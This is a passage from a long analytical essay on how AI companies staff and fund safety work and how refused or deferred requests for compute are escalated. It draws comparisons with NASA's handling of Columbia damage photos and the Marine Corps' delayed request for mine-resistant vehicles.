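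OpenAI later brought back the post of head of Preparedness. The job attracted attention in late 2025 for its unusually high pay, and in 2026 the company hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*. If nobody held the title between Candela and Scandinaro, the post was empty for at least nine months. The Preparedness staff may have kept working on the same risks during that time, but they would have had no one with that title to argue for more staff. One former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only empowered person in a safety role.

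OpenAI has also closed its Mission Alignment team. As with AGI Readiness, the closure alone doesn't show how many of the team's members still do the same kind of work.

Andrea Vallone's departure is harder to classify. Her reportedly "impossible" task was to protect the mental health of users who were growing attached to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI figures cited in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis*, roughly three million users showed signs of serious mental health emergencies, and more than a million a week talked to the chatbot about suicide.

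Vallone's task might have been impossible because she had too few people, because the company wanted a chatbot that was both engaging and hard to become attached to, or because nobody knows how to do it. Only the first of these is a staffing problem. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East lists her among several people who left OpenAI and attributes several of the departures to disputes over resources and priorities, but it doesn't say whether hers was one of them. No public account says how many posts she had or requested, so her case is weak evidence that OpenAI refuses requests for safety staff.

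### What the staff counts include

Safety staff counts differ widely because companies count different jobs. A hypothetical company might have 40 people researching how to control future AI systems, 110 testing and monitoring its current models, 250 protecting its computers from intruders, and 600 reviewing what users post. It could truthfully report 40, 150, 400 or 1,000 safety staff, depending on which groups it counted.

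Meta defines safety staff broadly. In written answers to senators, Meta (2024) said that about 40,000 people worked on safety and security, including content reviewers, engineers and security experts. That was up from 10,000 before it began expanding and 20,000 in 2018. It spent about $5 billion on the work in 2023, about $1 billion less than in 2022. When the senators asked how many employees worked on the sexual exploitation of children online, Meta replied that it doesn't divide its workforce that way.

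Clegg's complaint and Meta's figure of 40,000 can both be accurate. A company can employ tens of thousands of people to remove harmful content and still have too few engineers to redesign the features that lead teenagers to use Instagram compulsively. The 45 posts Clegg asked for would have added about 0.1 percent to the total. The cuts that Massachusetts lists, at least 116 posts and people, would have reduced it by about 0.3 percent. Neither change would show in a figure rounded to "around 40,000".

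Kokotajlo's figures of 30 and 16 are at the other extreme. He counted only people concerned with future, highly capable AI, and left out those working on the safety of OpenAI's existing models. His estimate is one of the few public figures for safety staff at an AI developer, and it is more than two years old. The figures for Anthropic's transfers of late 2026, dozens of people and then more than 100 others, are much more recent, but they leave out the staff who were already there.

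Outside assessments have the same difficulty. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, compares companies' safety practices in its AI Safety Index. Any staff count that a company supplies for such a comparison depends on which jobs it includes and how it counts people who spend only part of their time on safety. A useful count would give full-time equivalents for each kind of work, so that two people who each spend half their time on testing count as one. It would also list authorised and filled posts separately. If a company has filled only 30 of its 50 authorised safety posts, it has either trouble recruiting or a hiring freeze, and a single total would hide this.

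### Safety staff inside product teams

Companies often say they have spread safety work across the business, and there is a good argument for doing so. An engineer on a product team knows the code, sees new features while they are still easy to change, and can fix problems without persuading another department to do it. A separate unit may produce excellent reports that nobody uses. Meta's emails support this view. Dalton Smith wrote that the company had made a lot of progress on wellbeing research but little on getting it into its products. Hiring more researchers for a separate unit would not have solved that problem.

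Spreading safety staff out can also avoid duplication. Meta told the senators that its safety investments often cover several kinds of harm at once. Its work against fraud, for example, also covers scams in which criminals extort money by threatening to publish sexual images.

However, an embedded safety engineer's time is easier to divert than that of an engineer on a separate safety team. Suppose ten product teams have one safety engineer each, and before a big launch, each product manager borrows two days a week of that engineer's time to finish features. The company has lost the equivalent of four full-time safety engineers, although it hasn't closed a post and no manager has made a drastic change. To take four people from a separate team of ten, someone would have to ask its leader, who could object.

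Meta can reassign product engineers quickly. In 2026, it laid off about a tenth of its staff and, at around the same time, moved 20 to 30 percent of the engineers in its infrastructure and product teams to labelling data for AI training, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. Embarrassing failures followed, including one that let people take over Instagram accounts by asking an AI bot to change the email address. The newsletter doesn't specify whether any of the reassigned engineers worked on safety, but a safety engineer counted as part of a product team could have been among them.

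Embedding also makes cuts harder to see. Meta told the senators that it couldn't give a precise budget for child safety because the work is "embedded throughout the company". This may well be true, but it means that outsiders couldn't tell if the budget fell, and perhaps Meta's own executives couldn't either. The Washington Post (2023) reported that Meta had "reduced or decentralized" teams that protect users, which would look the same from outside. Clegg had complained in 2021 that the company's wellbeing work was both understaffed and fragmented. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures there were so siloed that "I could never really tell what we had promised" or who was working on it.

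A separate team is vulnerable because executives can abolish it in a single decision, as Meta did with Responsible Innovation. A closure at least attracts attention, but a loss of influence is harder to see, as when BP split up its central group of fire and explosion specialists.

No study appears to have compared the two arrangements at AI developers. Much probably depends on who decides what the safety engineers work on and who judges their performance. A company could seat them with the product teams but have the head of safety set their priorities and pay, so that product managers would need the head of safety's agreement to borrow them. The engineers would then have two bosses, and product teams might be slower to trust them with early designs. The company would also need to record how much time the engineers spent on safety work each month, since a count of posts would not show the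 two days a week that each product manager had borrowed.

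## Who can overrule a refusal, and where escalation fails

If OpenAI's research chiefs turn down the hospital-network team's request for 500 chips and the team thinks they are wrong, it can escalate the request to someone with more authority. That person may be able to provide the chips, but many of the committees in AI companies' safety policies can only give advice or delay a launch.

### The route at OpenAI

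At OpenAI, an engineer's request seems to go from the team leader to the manager with a flexible pool, then to Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki, and finally to the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI hasn't published this route as a procedure, and it has no public rule for appeals about chips.

OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), makes the chief executive, or someone he designates, responsible for "resourcing the implementation" of the framework, including extra work on safeguards. A team that needs chips for a test under the framework can therefore argue that the chief executive has to provide them. But the framework sets no minimum amount and no deadline for an answer. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but the April 2025 version still appears to be the latest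 public one.

The hospital-network team might also struggle to show that the framework covers its tests. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The attacks in the earlier example would do $10 billion in damage, so they would qualify only if thousands of patients died or were gravely injured. The team would do better to present the tests as evidence of the model's general hacking ability, which OpenAI tracks under the framework.

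The team could also turn to the Safety Advisory Group, the staff committee that reviews test results and recommends safeguards. The group can ask for more testing before making a recommendation, and can recommend longer-term investments. If the group asked for the hospital-network tests, the team would have a much stronger sponsor. But the group has no chips of its own, and OpenAI specifies that leaders can decide without it so that it cannot "filibuster".

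OpenAI's leaders also appoint the group's members and choose its chair. Members serve one-year terms, so one who kept siding with refused teams could lose their seat within a year. In April 2025 the chair was Sandhini Agarwal, whom a spokesperson described to Obsolete as "functionally heading up all of the governance work". The post rotates, so someone else may hold it now.

The Safety Advisory Group depends on other staff to run tests and write reports. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In November, OpenAI said that a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before it reaches outside users. It added that the group "may" review the resulting decisions, so some may never reach the group.

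The board is above the chief executive. In 2024 OpenAI made the board's Safety and Security Committee independent of management, with Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist, as chair. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* lists three other members: a technology executive, a retired general and a former corporate lawyer. The committee can delay a release over safety concerns, and terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025 confirmed that it can halt one.

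The board's power over chips is less explicit. Under the Preparedness Framework, the board may reverse a decision by OpenAI's leaders or order "a revised course of action", which could presumably include giving a team its chips. But the company's leaders brief the committee, and they are unlikely to volunteer that they refused a request. The committee can demand reports, but only if it knows what to ask about. Employees can raise concerns about how OpenAI carries out the framework, so the team has a way to alert someone. But with six weeks to go and a test that takes three, a part-time committee would have at most three weeks to learn of the dispute, understand it and act.

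### Reporting to the person who divides the chips

In March 2026 OpenAI reportedly put its safety teams under Chen, the chief research officer, and its security team under Greg Brockman, the president. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president, and Saachi Jain were overseeing safety work in September, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*. If the March arrangement still holds, their teams are under Chen, who is one of the two people who rank research projects and divide the chips.

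This arrangement lets Chen hear about an urgent test in an ordinary meeting and move chips the same day, without a negotiation between departments. It also makes safety leaders more likely to be present when he decides how large the flexible pools should be.

But Chen is also responsible for making the models more capable, and the chips for a safety test would probably come from other research that he runs. If he refuses, the head of safety has to appeal to someone above him, and as her boss he presumably has a large say in her pay and promotion. If she reported to the chief executive instead, she and Chen would be equals, and asking the chief executive to settle a dispute between them would be routine.

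In an example with invented numbers, the research chief grants 60 percent of the safety team's requests when the team reports to him, and the chief executive overturns 10 percent of his refusals. When the team does not report to him, he grants only 40 percent, but the chief executive overturns half of his refusals.

| | Safety under the research chief | Safety separate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Granted at first | 60% | 40% |
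| Granted on appeal | 4% | 30% |
| Granted in the end | 64% | 70% |

The separate team gets more in the end, but if an appeal takes four weeks, a three-week test granted on appeal will finish too late for a launch six weeks away. For such tests, the team under the research chief does better, by 60 percent to 40. Reporting to the research chief is therefore probably best for small, urgent requests. Independence matters more for large requests and for tests that might delay the chief's own model.

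Similarly, Brockman can order the infrastructure teams to make a security change at once, but he also runs the products that the change might delay. Glaese said the extra security measures for the Astra model may "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", and under this arrangement much of that disruption would fall on Brockman.

A company could keep most of the benefit of closeness by giving the head of safety the right to appeal any refusal to the chief executive within, say, three days, and to the board's committee a week later. She wouldn't need her boss's permission, and appealing would look less like disloyalty. OpenAI has not announced such a right.

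### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

At Anthropic, the person to ask is the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's policy on catastrophic risks. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July still requires the officer to oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources". This goes further than anything OpenAI asks of its Safety Advisory Group, but the policy doesn't define "sufficient" or authorise the officer to take chips from another team.

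The officer has more power over launches. The officer and the chief executive review each of Anthropic's published risk reports, decide whether the assessment is good enough, and decide on the resulting plans for development or release. An officer who has to approve a launch can put pressure on other executives to provide the chips for a test. The policy doesn't specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

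Anthropic has given this job to people who also hold senior technical jobs. In 2024 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder and the chief technology officer, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. Such an officer has the standing to get chips reassigned but may also be running the research that would lose them, which is much the same trade-off as at OpenAI.

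Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. The trust and the board usually receive a risk report after the two executives have approved it. Both must also approve the report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from competitors' models. Neither has a stated role in dividing chips.

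Anthropic publishes goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap partly to advance work that would otherwise be "challenging to appropriately prioritize and resource". It says such work can require sacrifices from several parts of the company and conflict with commercial priorities. If a project on the roadmap is refused resources, its team can point out that the company will have to report publicly on whether it met the goal. But Anthropic also says these goals are "not hard commitments", and many small tests presumably never appear on the roadmap.

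Until October 2024, Anthropic's testing method set a more exact rule, which was to use 1 percent of compute for elicitation (getting a model to show the most it can do). Anthropic replaced this with a general requirement to match the effort a real attacker might make, explaining that specific methods can become outdated. It had also found that testing every three months led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. The person who led the later rewrite of the policy argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety efforts. These complaints are reasonable, but a team could use simple arithmetic to show that it was short of compute under the 1 percent rule, and now it has to persuade others about what an attacker might do.

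An Anthropic employee who thinks the company is breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy can report it anonymously, and at least one of the executives who can receive these complaints doesn't work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets an update every quarter, which may come after a launch. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks only whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that an officer oversees resources without judging whether any team had enough.

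Google DeepMind has disclosed less about individual roles. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, since updated, named several councils that could review the company's response when a model approached a dangerous level of ability. Before general release of such a model, an appropriate council also had to accept the safety case, a written argument that the risks are under control. The framework did not give the councils chips to allocate. A Google researcher whose request was refused would probably have to appeal through the managers who set research priorities, and according to Anna Goldie, there are many of them.

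| Body | Chips and posts | Launches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advises | Advises |
| OpenAI's chief executive or designee | Decides | Decides |
| OpenAI's board and its safety committee | Board can reverse decisions | Can delay or halt |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Oversees whether resources are sufficient | Approves, with the chief executive |
| Anthropic's board and trust | No stated role | Must approve in some cases |
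| Google DeepMind's councils (2025) | No stated role | Review and approve in some cases |

### What outsiders require

A team whose request is refused might have a stronger case if a law obliged the company to pay for safety work. The closest thing to such a law is a measure in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree that their management bodies will oversee the allocation of appropriate resources to the people responsible for managing severe risks. These resources include staff, money, access to information and computing power.

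The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it helps companies comply with the AI Act, which is binding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. If Meta offers its most powerful models in the EU, it must still meet the Act's requirements for them, but it can do so in another way. From August 2026, the Act allows the European Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

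However, the code doesn't specify how much is "appropriate". It probably gives the Commission grounds to ask why a safety team had almost no chips for a year, but it doesn't entitle an engineer to 500 chips before a particular launch.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no comparable measure on resources. It applies most fully to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including its internal governance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. For a company with contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, the publicity would probably hurt more than the fine.

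A company that promised sufficient resources in the framework it published under SB 53 would have to keep the promise. But both OpenAI and Anthropic separate their voluntary policies from their legal compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit Californian and European rules. Its Preparedness Framework still covers its wider approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and says it deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. California can therefore probably enforce the Responsible Scaling Officer's duty over resources only if Anthropic repeated it in its legal framework.

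The most recent requirement is an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026, but no court can enforce it. Its provisions include internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An auditor could help a safety team whose request was refused if the audit covered requests for chips and the auditor reported to the board. However, a company can have excellent internal controls and still have a safety team that is far too small.

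### The pictures NASA didn't take

Two weeks before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA engineers began asking for pictures of its damaged wing. Like the hospital-network team, they wanted a resource they didn't control to find out whether there was a danger. In its *Report, Volume I* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced their requests through emails, recordings and interviews.

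Columbia took off on 16 January. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a good view of the damage. NASA could ask the US military to photograph the shuttle in orbit, and the investigators counted three separate requests for such pictures.

| Date | Who asked | Who received the request |
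| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 January | Bob Page, head of the group reviewing launch film | Wayne Hale, a senior shuttle manager |
| 21 January | Bob White, a manager at a NASA contractor | Lambert Austin, a senior shuttle manager |
| 21 January | Rodney Rocha, co-leader of the team assessing the damage | Paul Shack, a manager in Rocha's engineering department |

Rocha asked in an email whether NASA could "petition (beg) for outside agency assistance". He sent the request through his own engineering department, although the official route went through the managers running the flight. The investigators found that this weakened the request, because those managers thought it was something engineers would like to have rather than something the mission needed.

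On 22 January, Hale and Austin each contacted Defense Department representatives, and the military began to prepare. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, heard about this and asked several senior colleagues whether they required the pictures, and none did. She cancelled the request that day without asking the team assessing the damage. A NASA official then wrote to the military that the shuttle was in excellent shape and that future requests should come through official channels.

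Shack told Rocha that the managers weren't going to ask for pictures. Rocha wrote a reply calling the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it to the managers. He told the investigators that he didn't want to jump the chain of command.

The engineers had to estimate the damage without pictures, partly with a computer model designed for much smaller debris. On 24 January, another manager told Ham's team that the analysis showed no threat to the flight, but the summary left out most of the engineers' doubts. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

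The investigators found that NASA's managers had reversed the usual burden of proof. The engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe before they could get the pictures, but they needed the pictures to show it. The mission management team was supposed to meet every day but met only five times in a 16-day flight. NASA's safety staff attended meetings but mostly stayed quiet. Ham also had duties on the next shuttle mission, which NASA might have had to delay if it had judged falling foam dangerous.

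NASA's shuttle safety staff depended for much of their funding on the shuttle programme, whose decisions they were meant to check. In their report, the investigators recommended that NASA's headquarters have direct authority over those staff, and that the staff have separate resources. They also recommended an independent technical authority with no responsibility for schedules or costs. NASA should photograph every shuttle in orbit as a standard requirement, they said, so that no engineer would have to request the images.

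The pictures might not have saved the crew. NASA studied rescue options for the investigators and concluded that another shuttle, Atlantis, could perhaps have reached Columbia if managers had understood the damage early in the flight. That rescue would have been rushed and risky, and a photograph might not have shown the hole. But asking for the pictures would have taken very little effort, and the crew's lives were at stake.

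### Why people stop asking

Rocha had a strong opinion, technical standing and an email ready to send, and he still kept quiet. *Organizational Silence* (2000), by Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, suggests how such silence can become normal throughout an organisation. Employees come to believe that speaking up about problems is both futile and dangerous. Managers encourage both beliefs when they fear criticism, assume they know best, or treat disagreement as disloyalty. Centralised decisions and a lack of formal ways to send bad news upward make this worse.

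The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how common silence is. In a later study, Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees, mostly in professional jobs, and 85 percent recalled at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The sample is small, and nearly everyone who has worked for a few years could probably remember one such occasion. Many interviewees feared that others would see them as troublemakers or complainers.

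The two beliefs call for different remedies. Anthropic promises to protect people who report violations of its policy from retaliation, and SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report serious dangers. These protections address fear but do little for an engineer who expects the answer to be no. If a good request takes two days to prepare and she thinks it has a 5 percent chance of approval, she can expect to spend 40 working days preparing requests for each approval. She may sensibly spend the time on a smaller test using the chips she has.

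Anonymity doesn't help much with requests for chips either. An employee can anonymously report that a company skipped a required test, but colleagues will probably know which team wants 500 chips for hospital-network tests. SB 53's rule on follow-up is somewhat more useful. Large developers must send monthly updates to employees who report dangers through an internal anonymous channel, explaining what the company is doing about them. A company could similarly give each team whose request it refuses a written reason and a deadline for appealing. The team might still disagree, but it would have less reason to think that nobody had read its request.

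### How far the comparison with NASA goes

The hospital-network example most resembles Columbia in that the team cannot prove it needs the test until it has run it. An executive who demands evidence of danger before granting chips is repeating the demand NASA's managers made. It would be more reasonable to ask how bad the danger could be and whether the test would be likely to find it. In both cases, a request can also fail because it goes to the wrong person. If the team tells its research manager about the shortage but the Safety Advisory Group never hears of it, the group may recommend a launch without knowing what went untested.

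Safety specialists from other industries could design better tests for an AI company, but they would need the authority to get the tests done. David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, argues in an essay quoted by thezvi that AI companies should rely more on such expertise. He wrote that, as far as he knew, he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. NASA had a great deal of safety expertise in 2003, and its engineers asked for the right thing within days but didn't get it.

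The comparison is weaker on resources. The military could have photographed Columbia without NASA giving up anything comparable to 500 chips that another team wants. An AI executive may have 20 plausible safety requests and enough chips for ten, so some refusals will be right. For the same reason, NASA's rule making such pictures standard would be harder to copy. A developer could reserve a fixed amount of compute for testing before every major launch, but someone would still have to choose among the tests.

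An AI company also has more time than NASA did, because it can usually postpone a launch until a test is finished, while Columbia was already in orbit with limited supplies. A refusal is therefore harder to excuse when the launch date is the only obstacle. Postponing helps less when employees already use the model inside the company, because the danger may begin well before the public launch.

AI researchers can probably change employers more easily than NASA's shuttle engineers could, since rival companies compete for them. This may make them bolder, or it may lead the most worried to leave instead of appealing again. Those who stay may have shares they don't want to put at risk.

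Finally, the investigators could work backwards from a known disaster through NASA's records, matching each request to the manager who received it and the answer the engineers got. Nobody has published a comparable reconstruction of a refused request for chips at an AI developer. If a company refused the hospital-network tests and someone later used its model to attack a hospital, investigators might not be able to tell whether the tests would have found the weakness, or even whether anyone had asked to run them.

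## How requests are left without a decision

Suppose nobody approves or refuses the hospital-network team's request for 500 chips. The launch is six weeks away and the test takes three weeks, so the team can wait at most three weeks for an answer. Executives can use up that time in several ways without refusing the request.

| Form of deferral | What the team might hear | When it makes sense |
| --- | --- | --- |
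| No reply | Nothing | Rarely, after the first few days |
| More analysis | "Show us that the model can do this" | A quick trial could change the decision |
| Referral | "Ask the security department" | The other office has chips or expertise |
| Smaller substitute | "Run last year's tests for now" | The substitute covers the same danger |
| Next budget | "Raise it again in January" | The work isn't tied to a launch |

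An unmet request is easier to overlook when executives offer a smaller substitute than when they approve part of it. If they grant 200 of the 500 chips requested, everyone can see that 300 are missing. But if they offer last year's tests instead, they may believe they have dealt with the request, even though no one has examined the danger that prompted it.

Deferring a decision can make sense when the evidence is weak and waiting would improve it. If the team has never run its tests, executives could ask for a two-day trial on 20 chips. That would use 960 chip-hours, less than half a percent of the full request, and might show that the tests don't work. Demanding a month-long study wouldn't make sense, because the team couldn't finish it in time to run the test. Some demands for evidence are also impossible to meet, as the engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing found.

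Often no one person is responsible for deferring a request. If someone refuses a request, the team that made it can ask that person for reasons and appeal. But while the request is pending, everyone who handled it can truthfully say they didn't turn it down. In the meantime, whichever team already has the chips keeps using them.

### The Marines' request for mine-resistant vehicles

In early 2005, US Marines in Iraq's Anbar province relied on Humvees, light vehicles whose flat bottoms made them vulnerable to bombs buried in the road. Other countries had long used heavier vehicles with V-shaped hulls that protect the crew from a blast below. The Pentagon later called these mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicles, or MRAPs. On 17 February, Brigadier General Dennis Hejlik, the deputy commander of the Marine force in Anbar, signed an urgent request for 1,169 MRAPs. Gayl (2007) estimates in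 *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicle Case Study* that they would have replaced between a quarter and a third of the force's Humvees.

The fullest account of the request is the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008). The auditors conducted 68 interviews and traced the request through the offices that handled it.

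| Office | What it did in 2005 |
| --- | --- |
| Marine force in Anbar | Signed the request on 17 February |
| Marine Corps Forces Pacific | Approved it by email and forwarded it |
| Combat Development Command | Logged it on 22 February |
| The command's working group | Reviewed it in March but never drew up the required plan of action |
| Marine Corps Requirements Oversight Council | Heard three status briefings but never got a proposal to decide on |
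| Marine Corps Systems Command | Prepared to buy vehicles, then stopped because no approval came |

The oversight council could approve the request only after the working group brought it a plan. At the end of March the group sent a paper listing options to Lieutenant General James Mattis, who headed the Combat Development Command. The group's members later gave the auditors three versions of the paper and couldn't remember which one they had sent. The latest version recommended buying a limited number of mine-resistant vehicles immediately. Mattis said he had told his staff to keep working on a solution and didn't know why the group had never drawn up a plan.

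In June the head of the Marine Corps, General Michael Hagee, decided to replace every Humvee in Iraq with a factory-armoured model that was already in production. In reply to the email announcing this, the commander of Marine forces in the Pacific said the Marines needed more than armoured Humvees. On 8 August the working group's chairman told the council that there were no problems with the request and that Systems Command was developing a solution.

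The auditors found no sign that the working group did anything more. The command's tracking system had no entries for the request between 22 March 2005 and 7 November 2006, when an information technology specialist closed the file. By then, almost 21 months had passed since Hejlik signed the request, and nobody had approved or refused it.

Hagee told the auditors that he hadn't meant his decision on Humvees to stop the request. Some officials at the Combat Development Command believed that Marine Corps Forces Pacific had downgraded it to non-urgent, but staff at Forces Pacific had no record of doing so and didn't think they had the authority. *Tell Tale MRAPs*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, argues that declaring a request "not urgent" doesn't make it less urgent.

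### The reasons for the delay

The best defence of the Marine Corps is that armoured Humvees were available sooner. Hejlik later told the auditors that the Humvees had met the threat at the time, and that he had expected the new vehicles within two to five years. But his 2005 request gave the new vehicles priority 1 and called the need immediate. The auditors accepted the request over his later recollection, and were probably right to, because the delay had become a scandal by the time they spoke to him.

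The Arizona Daily Star reported that military officials also said no company could have supplied the vehicles quickly. The Marine Corps pointed out to the auditors that a separate May 2005 order for 122 vehicles took 13 months to fill. Of the nine manufacturers that won contracts in January 2007, four delivered late or didn't meet the requirements. The Department of Defense Inspector General agreed that industry wasn't ready in 2005 but concluded that it would have expanded if the Pentagon had placed orders. Systems Command had already identified nine possible suppliers and hoped to start delivering vehicles by March 2006. That date was probably optimistic, but slow production gave the Pentagon a reason to order early.

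Franz Gayl, a civilian science adviser at Marine headquarters, blames competition for money. In his account, officials saw the vehicles as a threat to their existing programmes and tried to meet the need through those instead, including one for an eventual successor to the Humvee. They also had the logistics department lead the assessment of the request, although the request concerned ground combat. The Marines in Anbar couldn't buy the vehicles themselves, because the law capped such purchases at $250,000 per system and each vehicle cost at least twice that.

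Gayl had strong views about the offices he was criticising, and his superiors didn't let him interview the people who worked there. The auditors did interview them and confirmed that the working group had discussed cost. The group had also discussed breakdowns among similar vehicles already in Iraq and whether such vehicles suited a force built to deploy quickly. Cost was therefore one of the reasons, but the evidence doesn't show that it was the main one.

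The working group failed to bring the council a plan, but several generals knew enough about the request to ask for one. An essay in Small Wars Journal is therefore only partly fair in blaming middle managers for keeping the request from senior generals. Mattis received the options paper, and the council heard about the request three times. At a safety meeting in March, the Corps' second-ranking general favoured mine-resistant vehicles and ordered a study of replacing the Humvee with one. The Combat Development Command couldn't show that anyone had carried out the study.

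### The purchase and the disputed deaths

In 2006 the Marines tried again, this time through a channel open to all the armed services. They asked for 185 vehicles in May and 1,000 more in July, and the Pentagon awarded the first contracts in November. In May 2007 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, made the vehicles the department's top purchasing priority. By October 2008 the Pentagon had ordered 15,830, more than 13 times as many as Hejlik had requested. The programme eventually produced about 27,000 vehicles at a cost of $45 billion, according to Diplomatic Courier's *Morbid Math*.

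People still disagree about how many deaths an earlier purchase would have prevented. Senators Joseph Biden and Kit Bond told Gates that up to 742 troops could have survived if the vehicles had arrived when the Marines asked for them, UPI (2007) reported. USA Today, in a passage reproduced by the Senate Democratic Caucus, gave the senators' range as 621 to 742. Gayl's study concluded that the Marine Corps' failure to act had left hundreds of Marines dead or injured, according to *Study faults vehicle choice* (Lardner, 2008).

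The senators' estimate is probably higher than what this request could have achieved. No manufacturer could have delivered the vehicles in February 2005. The estimate also seems to cover American troops in general, whereas Hejlik asked for enough vehicles for the most dangerous trips in one province.

Estimates also differ on how much safer the vehicles were. The inspector general reported that a Marine was four to five times less likely to be killed or injured in one than in an armoured Humvee. Ashton Carter, a senior Pentagon official, said troops were 14 times more likely to survive an explosion in one than in a Humvee, according to Breaking Defense (2012). But the economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan found no large reduction in deaths compared with factory-armoured Humvees.

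In a reply to Gayl's criticism, Rohlfs and Sullivan explain that they measured all of a unit's casualties rather than casualties per attack. The two measures can give different results. If insurgents respond to a stronger vehicle by attacking soldiers on foot, more people survive each attack on a vehicle, but the unit may lose as many soldiers as before. However, the economists studied Army units, so their result may not apply to Marines on the long supply roads of Anbar.

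The Pentagon's own figures for the whole programme have varied widely. According to *Pentagon lowers the estimate of lives saved by MRAPs*, it once estimated that the vehicles had saved as many as 40,000 lives, but a senior official later admitted that this was too high. Diplomatic Courier gives a later minimum of just over 2,000.

The inspector general didn't estimate how many deaths the delay caused. The delay probably caused some, because an order in mid-2005 could have put at least some vehicles in Anbar by the summer of 2006, when insurgents began using more bombs that exploded under vehicles. Preventing hundreds of deaths would have required many more vehicles, or much faster production, than the request would have brought.

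### An explicit refusal in Somalia

In September 1993 Major General Thomas Montgomery, who commanded US forces in Somalia, asked for tanks and armoured fighting vehicles. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, supported him. The defence secretary, Les Aspin, turned the request down later that month, when the US government was trying to reduce its military role there. On 3 October, Somali fighters shot down two American helicopters in Mogadishu and trapped a group of soldiers overnight. Eighteen Americans died in the battle, and the rescuers had to borrow Pakistani tanks and Malaysian armoured carriers.

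Aspin later said he would have decided differently if he had known what was coming, and he announced his resignation in December. Nobody can be sure how many lives the armour would have saved, but Congress and the public knew who had refused it and could ask him why. In the Marines' case, the auditors interviewed most of the senior officers involved and still couldn't name anyone who had decided against the vehicles.

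The Somalia mission also led to a warning about mines. An Army report in June 1994 described the Humvee as a death trap if it hit an anti-tank mine, even with the extra protection fitted for Somalia. It recommended that troops cross unsecured areas only in mine-resistant vehicles. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that both the Army and the Marine Corps had received this report nine years before the invasion of Iraq. Putting off a large purchase was easier to defend then, because nobody knew where the next war would be.

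### Urgent channels and lists for Congress

The Pentagon's usual way of buying equipment can take many years, so the armed services have urgent channels for troops already in combat. Hejlik used one, and his case shows that marking a request urgent doesn't guarantee a quick answer. The Navy's auditors examined 29 urgent Marine requests in 2007 and found that it took about six months on average just to identify and approve a solution, according to the Project on Government Oversight's *Government Audit Marine Corps Rapid Acquisition System Not Effective*.

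One Marine force that served in Iraq counted more than 130 urgent requests and said that fewer than 10 percent had succeeded, according to briefing slides described in the Project on Government Oversight's *LEAKED DOCUMENT*. The force was counting its own requests, and some may have deserved to fail.

A separate report by the Department of Defense Inspector General found that Marines who deployed to Iraq in 2006 also lacked a laser for warning off approaching drivers. After the Marine Corps had bought an approved model, their force spent $323,324 on 28 lasers of a type the Corps had not approved, and never used them in Iraq.

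The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has reviewed the Pentagon's channels for urgent requests several times. In *Warfighter Support* (2010), after 23 case studies, GAO concluded that these channels were faster than ordinary purchasing, but that the Pentagon couldn't fully assess how well they worked. The next year, GAO counted at least 31 bodies involved in urgent requests. With so many, an office can easily refer a request elsewhere, and a commander may struggle to find out who has it.

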